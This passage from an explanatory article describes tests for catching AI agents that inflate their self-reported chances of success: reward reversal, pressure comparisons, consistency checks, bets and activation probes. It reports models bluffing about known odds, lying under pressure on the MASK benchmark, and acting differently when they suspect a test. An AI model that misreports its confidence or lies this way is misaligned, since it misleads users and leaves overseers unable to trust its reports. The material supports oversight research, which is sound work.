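$$r_{\text{reward}} - r_{\text{neutral}} = (b_{\text{reward}} - b_{\text{neutral}}) + (g_{\text{reward}} - g_{\text{neutral}})$$

As long as the reward doesn't change the agent's belief, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference is a change in the reporting gap. The overseer doesn't need to run any of the tasks, because the true chance of success doesn't appear in the difference. Belief error cancels, as does any reporting gap that is the same in both sessions. The test therefore measures the change in the gap but not its initial size.

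The possible causes of an inflated estimate predict different changes from the neutral session:

| What drives the estimate | Highest estimate wins | Lowest estimate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | no change | no change |
| Trained reporting habit | no change | no change |
| Reaction to any mention of competition | rise | rise |
| Strategic misreporting | rise | fall |

Without the reversed reward, an agent that sounds more confident whenever a prompt mentions competition would look strategic. The two rewarded prompts differ by a single word, so tone is unlikely to explain a difference in the agent's estimates.

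*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a similar pairing to measure lying. The researchers pressured a model to make a false statement, then asked it about the same matter three times without pressure. If those three answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief on the matter. Repeating the neutral question is also worthwhile for self-estimates, because they can change even when the reward stays the same.

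Zhou and colleagues measured this movement in their selection experiment, which used 200 search queries and six agents built on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When they asked for an agent's confidence a second time with no reward, it differed from the first report by an average of 0.185, up or down. They measured the 0.218 rise under selection from that second neutral report, so ordinary variation doesn't explain it. None of the agents below the cut-off crossed it when asked again without a reward, but 96% did when selection was the only reward.

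They didn't try rewarding low confidence, so some of the rise could be a reaction to the mention of selection. But adding a penalty for inaccuracy removed about two thirds of the rise, which suggests the agents were attending to the payoffs.

### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks depends on how much the paired differences vary. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, it is roughly

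$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *d* is the average shift the overseer wants to detect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point shift takes (2.8 × 25 / 10)², or about 49 tasks. Detecting a 5-point shift takes 196. Asking about each task several times and averaging the answers reduces *s*, but the repeats don't count as extra tasks.

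Forty-nine tasks are enough to detect a large shift but not a small one. With the same standard deviation, a shift as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found could be detected with about ten tasks. Arghal and colleagues found that stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points on real mathematics questions, and detecting a shift that small would take 400 tasks. An overseer who stopped at 49 would miss it about five times in six.

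Reversing the reward also helps here. If an agent adds 10 points when high estimates are rewarded and subtracts 10 when low ones are, its estimates in the two sessions differ by 20 points. Detecting that difference by comparing the sessions directly takes about a quarter as many tasks as detecting a 10-point difference.

### An agent that knows its odds

Rewards can change an agent's beliefs, for instance by making it think harder about a task. In their Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues ruled this out by telling the model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, its true chance of success. Each prompt gave it either an easy task, with a 0.85 chance of success, or a hard one, with a 0.15 chance. The model then had to report one of those two figures to a user described in the prompt as rational. It earned a fee of 0.10 if the user delegated the task to it and nothing if she did the task herself.

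The researchers varied how honest and how able the user thought the agent was, and how much the current fee mattered relative to the next one. In each of the 100 resulting situations, they asked the model about an easy and a hard task 20 times. The model gave the high figure on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones, so nearly all of its misreporting was inflation.

The prompt gave the model the goal of earning fees. It included the lines "Choose your signal to maximize your total weighted payoff over 2 rounds" and "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY," along with a note that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability, in either direction". The model was therefore following instructions that permitted misreporting. The 56% shows that it will inflate its confidence to pursue a goal it has been given, but not that it would adopt such a goal by itself.

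There was no neutral session in this part of the study, so the 56% isn't a paired difference. The best evidence that the model responded to its payoffs is that bluffing rose from about 50% of hard tasks to about 65% as the weight on the present fee rose from 5% to 65% of the total. The prompts were otherwise identical, so a change of wording can't explain the increase. Most of it came between weights of 45% and 65%. In the theory, an agent whose reputation wouldn't survive a failure switches to constant bluffing at a weight of 46%.

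The model made the same jump when its reputation was safe, although in theory it should then have bluffed every time. Its own forecasts help explain this. The prompt made it write down the total it expected to earn from each report over the current round and the next. When the two totals differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But its forecasts were too pessimistic. It put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at only 68% in situations where she was certain to, and it expected less than half of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed.

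The model's bluffing also depended on the prompt. When the researchers ran the same 100 situations with several other prompts, the rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86%, with the lowest rate coming from the prompt behind the headline figure. When they asked only for a report, the model bluffed more as the present fee gained weight, but its bluffing changed little with how far the user trusted it. When they also asked it to guess what the user would do, the pattern reversed. An overseer could therefore reach different conclusions about an agent's strategy from two reasonable versions of the same test.

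### The same game with real questions

Arghal and colleagues also ran a paired comparison on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence in its answer, once after a plain request and once inside the game. The game prompt again told it to maximise its payoff and called it "a STRATEGIC agent". They collected 1,088 pairs of answers from 478 questions.

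| | Plain request | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence, and the rest came from worse answers. The researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, lifted its length limit or removed its instruction to reason.

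This complicates the verdict, because the model's belief may have changed along with its answers. Its reporting gap grew by 0.096 if its belief fell as much as its accuracy did (0.061), but by only 0.035 if its belief stayed the same. Freezing the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

The loss of discrimination doesn't depend on why accuracy fell. Inside the game, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as when the researchers asked plainly. The model also stopped using most of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1.0, and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% when asked plainly. The lost discrimination can't be corrected afterwards, as a uniform rise in confidence could be.

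When the model's plain confidence was below 0.60, it reported 0.60 or more in the game 65% of the time. That is similar to the bluffing rate in the game with known odds, but some of it is probably noise. On questions selected because the model happened to give a low figure, its next figure will tend to be higher regardless of the reward. The researchers could have measured this effect by asking for the model's plain confidence a second time.

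### What the misreports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much this behavior would hurt a user. In their game, a finished task is worth 1.00 to her, and doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, so she nets 0.50. If she delegates, she nets an average of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 from an easy task and 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 from a hard one. Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 0.25 from each easy task she delegates and loses 0.45 each time a bluff leads her to delegate a hard one, which cancels the gain from nearly two easy tasks.

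Averaged over all the situations, a user who took reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss came from information the reports no longer carried, and she couldn't have recovered it even if she had known exactly how often the agent bluffed. She could have avoided the rest by discounting high reports properly.

The loss is much larger with weaker agents, because they have more hard tasks to bluff on. If all agents are strategic and find 80% of tasks easy, she loses 36% of the possible gain. If they find only 20% easy, she loses 562% of it, which leaves her much worse off than if she had used no agent. She breaks even when about 64% of the agents are the abler kind.

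These figures depend partly on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second of two rounds, where about two thirds of the loss falls. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round. On the other hand, they based the calculation on the prompt that produced the least bluffing. With the worst of the other prompts, the loss would have been 85%.

### Advisors that added their bias openly

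*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. The study used Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk to test eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 39,569 messages. The language model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, but the language model's payoff is highest when the action exceeds the number by a fixed bias of up to 0.12.

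The models almost never gave the broad intervals that the theory predicts. They typically stated the true number plus their bias, for example 0.72 for a true number of 0.60 and a bias of 0.12. On a scale where 1 means the receiver can fully work out the true number, their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, while the theory's most informative arrangement scores between 0.18 and 0.53. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told them to maximise their payoff or stressed honesty.

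Some of the models could use the vaguer strategy. When the prompt named the right number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The researchers then named an impossible number of intervals to test whether the capable models were calculating or just complying with the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%, so GPT-5.5 may have been reproducing a familiar solution.

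The researchers conclude that the models had the strategic capability but not the propensity to use it unasked. However, vagueness wouldn't have helped them. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. With a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed everything had an expected loss of 0.0144, against 0.0496 for one that used the theory's intervals. Adopting intervals made the models worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A self-interested sender and an honest one would both have avoided vagueness here, and the researchers say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would help them.

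The results are less reassuring for an overseer who takes the numbers literally. The stated numbers rose almost exactly one for one with the bias, even when the prompt stressed honesty. Under the paired test, this is a change in the profitable direction, and a receiver who took 0.72 at face value would have chosen the sender's preferred action. The numbers may not have been meant as false claims, since a bare number could also be a suggested action. Asking explicitly for the true value would settle this, and so would a downward bias, which the researchers didn't try.

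### Praise for caution or for confidence

Sometimes the only incentive is approval from the person asking. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, the same mathematics problems with two sets of instructions. One praised caution and the other praised confident, concise answers. They ran each combination of instructions and reasoning effort 24 times.

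When confidence was praised, the model gave eight confident wrong answers, compared with four when caution was praised. It also expressed doubt less often, in 4% of runs against 13% to 17%. With numbers this small, the difference in confident errors could easily be chance. Both differences are in the direction one would expect from a model that adjusts its manner to please, but there was no payoff to gain and no numerical estimate to compare.

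Praise for caution also affected the model's work. Its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer, and at high reasoning effort the model got 79% of the problems right instead of 67%. An incentive to sound careful may make a model actually take more care, in which case its lower confidence is partly a change of belief. An overseer can guard against this by collecting the agent's notes on each task once, under neutral instructions, and supplying the same notes in every session.

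### Playing an assigned part

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the models were acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often use fictional scenarios because models rarely deceive in their usual role, and that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most studies of strategic deception rely on explicit prompts or strong guidance, and regards it as unresolved whether their results extend to deception without instructions.

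Instructions can greatly change how often a model lies. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% when the prompt told it to deceive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 53% to 86%. The second prompt also supplied a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole increase. A test that used only the second prompt would have made the two models look nearly identical, hiding the large gap between them when lying was merely useful.

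Other agents often misreport even without permission. In a game about managing shared resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents went against 44% of the intentions they declared when they had no permission to lie, and 65% when they did. In some of these cases the agents may have changed their minds after declaring an intention, a problem that doesn't arise with forecasts of success.

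Role-play can also change what a model believes, at least for the length of a session. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a role-playing prompt may make a model sincerely believe something false, so that its answer isn't a lie. This is unlikely in the Confidence Game with known odds, where the prompt stated a 0.15 chance of success, but it could have happened with the mathematics questions.

One control is to describe the consequences and leave out the goal. Instead of "maximize your payoff", the prompt would say only that estimates below 0.60 go to a human reviewer. But an agent that doesn't care about review has no reason to misreport, so if its estimates don't rise, the overseer can't tell whether it is honest or indifferent. Running both versions is better. If estimates rise only when the prompt assigns the goal, the agent can misreport for gain but hasn't done so without being given that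 goal.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the agent is role-playing. If a vendor deploys an agent with instructions to maximise revenue, users will get the same inflated estimates whether the model has adopted that aim or is only acting it out. In that case, the overseer needs a test that uses the vendor's actual prompt.

### Wording and reversed rewards

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence without any reward. A prompt about winning a job is likely to sound more assertive than one about record-keeping, so a session with the same tone but no reward is needed to separate the two effects. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) used a similar control to study deliberate underperformance. One prompt told a model to do badly, and another mentioned a high-stakes test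 and close scrutiny but didn't ask for bad answers. For the login bug, the matching prompt might say that the job is important and that several agents are giving estimates, but that a lottery will decide who gets it.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend neutral phrasing, or running every item with two framings and reporting the difference. Any single wording may have quirks, so it is safer to write several versions of each prompt and check that the shift appears in most of them.

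Reversing the reward is a more demanding test, because a model that has merely picked up the manner of a role will fail it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers gave a model a profit-maximising persona, and it concealed more information, even when concealment worked against its stated objective. If the researchers had tested only cases where concealment was profitable, they would have taken this for strategy. To run the same test on the Confidence Game, researchers would reward the agent when the user does the task herself, and see whether it starts reporting low confidence on easy tasks.

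The agent's estimates may also fail to reverse because it can't work out which estimate would benefit it. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents manipulated a simple system successfully but often hurt themselves when they tried to manipulate a more complicated one. The overseer should therefore ask the agent, in a separate session, which estimate would win the job. If the agent doesn't know, the overseer can infer little about its honesty from its unchanged estimates.

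### Recognising a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would at work, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can distort results in either direction. The agent might behave well because someone is watching, so its estimates would stay the same in every session and the overseer would wrongly clear it. Or it might treat the test as a game without consequences and inflate its estimates freely, causing a false alarm. The Confidence Game's prompt could have had this second effect, because its payoff formulas and two labelled types of agent make it read like a laboratory experiment.

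*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behavior of just one model in depth. A model's remarks about being tested therefore justify doubting a result but not discarding it.

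An overseer has an advantage over a laboratory here because she has real work to assign. She can use tasks from her backlog and put the approval rule where an agent would normally find it, such as the project's contributor guide. She can also set the approval threshold at random for each task, within acceptable limits, and check whether the agent's estimates move with it. If the estimates cluster just above 0.60 when the threshold is 0.60, and just above 0.80 when it is 0.80, honest error could hardly explain the pattern.

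### Habits that ignore the reward

None of these controls can detect a trained habit of overstatement, because it is the same in every session and cancels out of the difference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes one likely source of this habit. Most benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, which rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt. A model trained to do well on such benchmarks might state 0.90 when its best internal estimate is 0.60, regardless of who wins the job.

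One further session that rewards only accuracy can catch some of these cases. There is some evidence that models respond to such a reward. In a pilot study with fictional money, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Their predictions were right about 99% of the time when they staked 40,000 coins or more and much less reliable on tiny bets, although betting didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. If an agent's estimate of the login bug drops from 0.90 to 0.65 when only accuracy is rewarded, without any new information, its usual figure probably wasn't its best estimate. If it still states 0.90, it may believe that figure or be unable to drop the habit of reporting it, and the overseer can't find out which by changing the reward again.

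## Checking estimates against other answers and choices

If an agent states 0.90 for the login bug regardless of the reward, the overseer can still compare that figure with the agent's other answers and actions. She can ask about each step of the job, repeat the question under pressure, or offer the agent a choice that makes sense only at certain odds. These comparisons test whether its answers are consistent, which is easier to establish than whether they are honest.

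### Estimates for the steps and for the whole

An agent's chance of completing a task can't be higher than its chance of completing any step the task requires. Suppose the agent must reproduce the login fault before fixing it, and it estimates a 0.85 chance of completing the whole job but a 0.70 chance of reproducing the fault. At least one of those estimates is wrong, and the overseer knows this before any work starts.

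The steps also set a lower limit. If the job consists of repairing the code (0.90) and moving the stored passwords to a new format (0.80), the figure for the whole should lie between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on how far the two steps tend to fail together. A conditional question replaces the range with a single value:

$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{finds the cause}) \times P(\text{fixes it, given that it found the cause})$$

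An agent that states 0.80 for finding the cause and 0.75 for the fix after that should state 0.60 for the whole.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten rules of this kind into a test for models that forecast world events. They score each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's stated odds. If the agent states 0.85 for the whole job and 0.70 for one step, a bettor could sell it a ticket for $0.85 that pays $1 if the job succeeds, and buy one from it for $0.70 that pays $1 if the step succeeds. The bettor is then $0.15 ahead. If the job succeeds, the step has succeeded too, so the two payouts cancel. If only the step succeeds, the bettor gains another $1.

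The actual measure uses a market with logarithmic prices, which treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. For two figures *a* and *b* that ought to be equal, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right)$$

The same formula works for a whole task and one of its steps when the whole is given the higher probability. An estimate of 0.85 for the whole and 0.70 for the step scores 0.033. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at a score of 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. A 15-point gap scores less near the middle of the scale (0.023 for 0.50 and 0.65) than near the top (0.099 for 0.84 and 0.99).

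Models often failed these checks. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite. It failed 41% of the conditional checks on market questions and 66% of those on questions drawn from news articles. But it also failed 56% of the checks that only reworded a market question. Much of the apparent incoherence may therefore be variation from one run to the next, so an overseer should ask the same question several times before drawing conclusions from a mismatch between answers to different questions.

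Coherence is some evidence of accuracy. Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those with worse scores on the conditional check tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Stronger models are probably better at both, which would explain some of this. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. When the researchers adjusted a small model's forecasts to agree with one another, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

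Some checks are also very easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewordings, though it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

### Costs that should add up

An agent's token or dollar forecasts for the parts of a job should add up to its forecast for the whole job only if the overseer asks for averages. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which costs $2 nine times in ten and $20 otherwise. A typical step costs $2, and ten of those add up to $20. But in about two jobs out of three at least one step costs $20, so the typical cost of the whole job is $38. An honest agent that gave typical costs for both the steps and the job would appear to contradict itself by $18.

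The growing conversation can also make a correct estimate look inflated. In the earlier example, a run of 20 calls read 385,000 tokens and a run of 40 calls read 1.37 million. An agent that gave both figures correctly would seem to have nearly doubled its estimate for the long job, since two short jobs add up to only 770,000. The overseer has to ask how many tokens each part will read at its place in the full run, including the text left by earlier parts.

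### What incoherence reveals about the cause

A failed check proves that at least one figure is wrong, but an honest agent with muddled beliefs will fail many checks. A careful misreporter can pass them all. Suppose an agent believes it has a 0.80 chance of finding the cause and a 0.75 chance of fixing it after that, so 0.60 overall. If it wants to state 0.90 overall, it can state 0.96 and 0.94 for the steps, which multiply to about 0.90.

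Cruder misreporting makes an agent's estimates inconsistent. If the same agent adds 0.15 to every figure, it states 0.95 and 0.90 for the steps and 0.75 for the whole task, although the stated step figures imply 0.855. If it inflates only the figure that decides approval, it states 0.90 for a task whose steps imply 0.60. This second pattern is weaker evidence of misreporting than it seems, because an honest agent could also produce it by judging the whole task on how routine it looks and thinking harder about each step.

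The overseer can tell confusion from strategic inflation by varying which estimate she uses to approve jobs, as she varied the reward before. In some sessions she uses the estimate for the whole job, and in others the estimate for the hardest step. If the excess moves to whichever estimate she uses, confusion is a poor explanation. Asking about steps also makes coherent inflation riskier for the agent, since it must overstate several figures and she can check each one against what happens.

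### The same question under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's answer under pressure with three neutral answers. It tests factual claims rather than forecasts, but much of its design also applies to forecasts. Each of its 1,500 examples uses a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A second language model records which version of the claim each answer asserts, and a program compares the records. A pressured answer counts as a lie if it differs from the neutral answers, whether or not those are true.

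The researchers also check the neutral answers for logical consistency. For yes-or-no claims, they follow the three repeats with two related questions, and if a model contradicts itself on any of them, they classify it as having "no belief" and don't count its answer as a lie. They record evasive answers separately. The "no belief" label protects a confused model from a false accusation, but the main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can also score well by having no beliefs.

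| | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of clear cases | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 14% | 73% | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 48% | 26% | 73% | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 34% | 56% | 33% | 63% |
| Grok 2 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 37% | 18% | 71% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score here mainly because it rarely gave two clear answers to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better among clear cases. The same problem affects the benchmark's best-known result, that models trained with more computing power lie more. This relationship weakened when the researchers left out cases where the model had no belief, and disappeared when they also ran each pressured prompt ten times. Repeated runs also matter when testing a single model, because one run misses many of the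 lies it sometimes tells.

Newer models' honesty scores range from 42% to 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. Between a quarter and a third of responses were evasive or showed no belief. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, however, describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports that two of seven newer models were much more honest than their computing power would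 predict, while most of the others followed the old downward trend.

A measured dishonesty rate can depend as much on the grading rules as on the model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a version of the test that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. Grok 2's 63% isn't comparable because it was measured under the original rules, and an unknown part of the drop since then comes from the rule change.

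To apply the design to self-estimates, the overseer would ask the agent in several neutral sessions how likely it is to fix the login bug, then ask again in a session where, for example, a manager writes that the client is losing patience and needs to hear good news. Probabilities vary too much between runs to expect an exact match, so she would compare the pressured estimate with the spread of the neutral ones. If those are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, a pressured 0.90 stands out. If they are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, the agent has no stable estimate, and 0.90 is weak evidence about its honesty. She should report such cases separately instead of counting them as honest.

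A prompt that pressures the agent must not also give it evidence about the job. MASK avoids prompts that mention new findings, since a model might sensibly change its mind, and a manager's remark that the code is well tested would likewise give an agent reason to change its forecast. If the prompt adds no evidence, the comparison can show that the agent tells different people different things about the same job. It can't detect inflation already present in the neutral answers, and an agent told to reassure a client may be writing the requested message rather than giving its own estimate.

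### Bets

Choices are harder to fake than further statements, at least when a bad choice carries a penalty. In the betting pilot described earlier, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models bet fictional coins at even odds, and their accuracy rose with the size of their bets. They were right on 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins, 76% of those up to 10,000, 89% of those up to 40,000 and nearly all of the larger ones.

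The stakes ranked the predictions well, but they can't be read as probabilities. At even odds, a tiny stake suggests that the model is nearly undecided, yet the tiny bets won about three times in four. Strategy explains some of this mismatch. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every prediction in the opening round, which would account for 150 of the 871 tiny bets, and raised its stakes only after seeing some results. The pilot also doesn't test whether an agent's bets match its self-estimates, because the models bet on other models' answers and never stated a probability.

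An overseer could test that by offering the agent that states 0.90 a bet that pays $1 if it fixes the login bug and costs $4 if it fails. The bet breaks even at a 0.80 chance of success, and at 0.90 it is worth $0.50 on average. If the agent refuses, it may believe its chance is below 0.80, or it may just dislike risk, as the models choosing contracts did.

An evaluator can rule out risk aversion as the reason an agent's choice doesn't match its stated estimate by offering two gambles with the same prize. The agent chooses between receiving $1 if it fixes the bug and receiving $1 if a random draw with a 0.80 chance comes up. Both options are risky, so risk aversion favours neither. If the agent states a 0.90 chance of fixing the bug but picks the draw, its choice contradicts its estimate. It may have made an error or reached a different estimate in that run rather than misreported, but the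 same contradiction across a large batch of tasks would be difficult to put down to chance.

### Abstaining

An agent's decision to decline a question is also evidence of its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated them with an added option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 57% of the time. The probability it had given its answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. With each 0.1 increase in that probability, GPT-4o became about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 0.77.

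The researchers calculated those probabilities by rescaling the model's output probabilities, not by asking the model. But they also asked the models to state their confidence, in a separate step before abstaining was an option. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for the output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence therefore seems to share something with whatever guides its choices, even where it poorly predicts whether its answers are right.

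The experiment on Gemma 3 27B described earlier showed that the link is causal for the internal signal. Gemma's abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0% under the strongest push towards confidence.

Even so, a model can act on its confidence incorrectly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. When its output confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below that, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. This was largely due to the prompt's wording. Of 20 rewordings the researchers tried, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

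Neither model had anything to gain from these mistakes. If an agent claims 80% confidence but declines a job that requires only 50%, an overseer might suspect that it inflated its estimate when it was only being overcautious. Before treating such a mismatch as evidence of inflation, the overseer needs to know how the agent applies thresholds when its estimate has no consequences.

### Delegating

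Agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choice can also be misleading, because the statement may cause the choice. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, interrupted models' reasoning about a question at a fixed point and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued reasoning and either answered or called a tool for help. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in the choice came from that sentence.

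For nine open models on two sets of multi-step questions, doubt raised the rate of calling the tool by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. At the median, only 42% of the changed decisions went the right way, which meant towards the tool on questions the model had failed without it, or towards answering directly on questions it had got right without it. Changing decisions at random would have done almost as well, with a median difference of 2 points.

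When left to decide for themselves whether to call the tool, the models chose a little better. In 17 of the 18 combinations of open model and question set, they called it more often on questions they failed than on questions they could answer, though typically by only about 6 percentage points. Even when the prompt offered a free expert that was always right, they answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves.

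The experimenters wrote the sentences, so the study doesn't show whether the models' own reports are honest. It does show a danger in asking an agent for an estimate and then asking, in the same session, whether it wants help. An agent that has just written "I am 90% confident" may decline help because it wrote that, in which case the overseer's first question produced the agreement between the two answers. The contract experiment described earlier has this weakness.

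Separate sessions prevent this but bring back variation between runs, which creates mismatches between estimates and choices even in honest agents. The best compromise is probably to collect estimates and choices in different sessions over many tasks and check whether the choices consistently depart from the estimates in one direction. Random variation should make choices too bold about as often as too timid, while inflated estimates would make them consistently more cautious than the estimates imply.

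### When a choice counts as evidence

The comparison also depends on what the agent gains from each answer. If it earns a fee for every job it keeps, whether or not it succeeds, then giving a high estimate and declining help both help it keep the job. An honest agent and a misreporter would both say 0.90 and carry on alone, so the overseer could not distinguish them by checking whether their estimates and choices were consistent.

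The choice is informative when an agent gains by stating an inflated estimate but loses by acting on it. Suppose a high estimate wins approval, and the agent can then either hand the job over at no cost or keep it, earning $1 if it succeeds and losing $4 if it fails. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.90 keeps the job, but one that stated 0.90 while believing 0.60 hands it over, because keeping it would lose $1 on average.

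But if the agent knows that the overseer is watching for this, it may keep the job to make its estimate look honest. It will do so whenever approval, or its reputation for honesty, is worth more to it than the $1 it expects to lose. The penalty therefore has to matter to the agent and outweigh what it gains from being believed. In the betting pilot, fictional coins had a purpose because the prompt told the models to maximise their balance. An agent without such a goal might bet carelessly, and its bets would then be little evidence of its honesty, whether or not they matched its estimates.

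Even a well-designed choice can't show that an agent's belief is wrong. An agent that sincerely believes its chance of success is 0.90, when it is actually 0.60, will keep the job and lose $1 on average, and its choice will still be consistent with its estimate.

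## Reading confidence from a model's internal states and reasoning

Changing rewards, applying pressure and offering bets all test an agent from the outside. Someone who can run the model on their own hardware can also look for a forecast in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Only the developer can do this for a closed commercial model, so researchers mostly work with open models, many of them small. An overseer might find that the activations point to a 0.60 chance of fixing the login bug when the agent states 0.90. Whether this difference is evidence of misreporting depends on what the 0.60 measures.

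### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe, the small classifier that reads a forecast from a model's activations, a researcher has the model attempt many tasks, saves the activations at a chosen layer and moment, and records which attempts succeed. If *h* is the saved list of numbers, the simplest probe computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + c)}}$$

where *s* is the predicted chance of success. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *c* that best fit the recorded outcomes, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researcher then applies the probe to tasks it hasn't seen and compares its predictions with the model's stated figures for the same attempts. All attempts at one task must go either into training or into testing, because otherwise the probe could score well just by recognising the task.

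*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used this method on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. On 3,020 test forecasts, the model's stated confidence was about right below 0.5 and much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The researchers also trained probes for two general-purpose models.

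| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, the probe halved the calibration error but ranked the forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence did. An overseer might have got the same benefit by rescaling the stated confidence against past results. On competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

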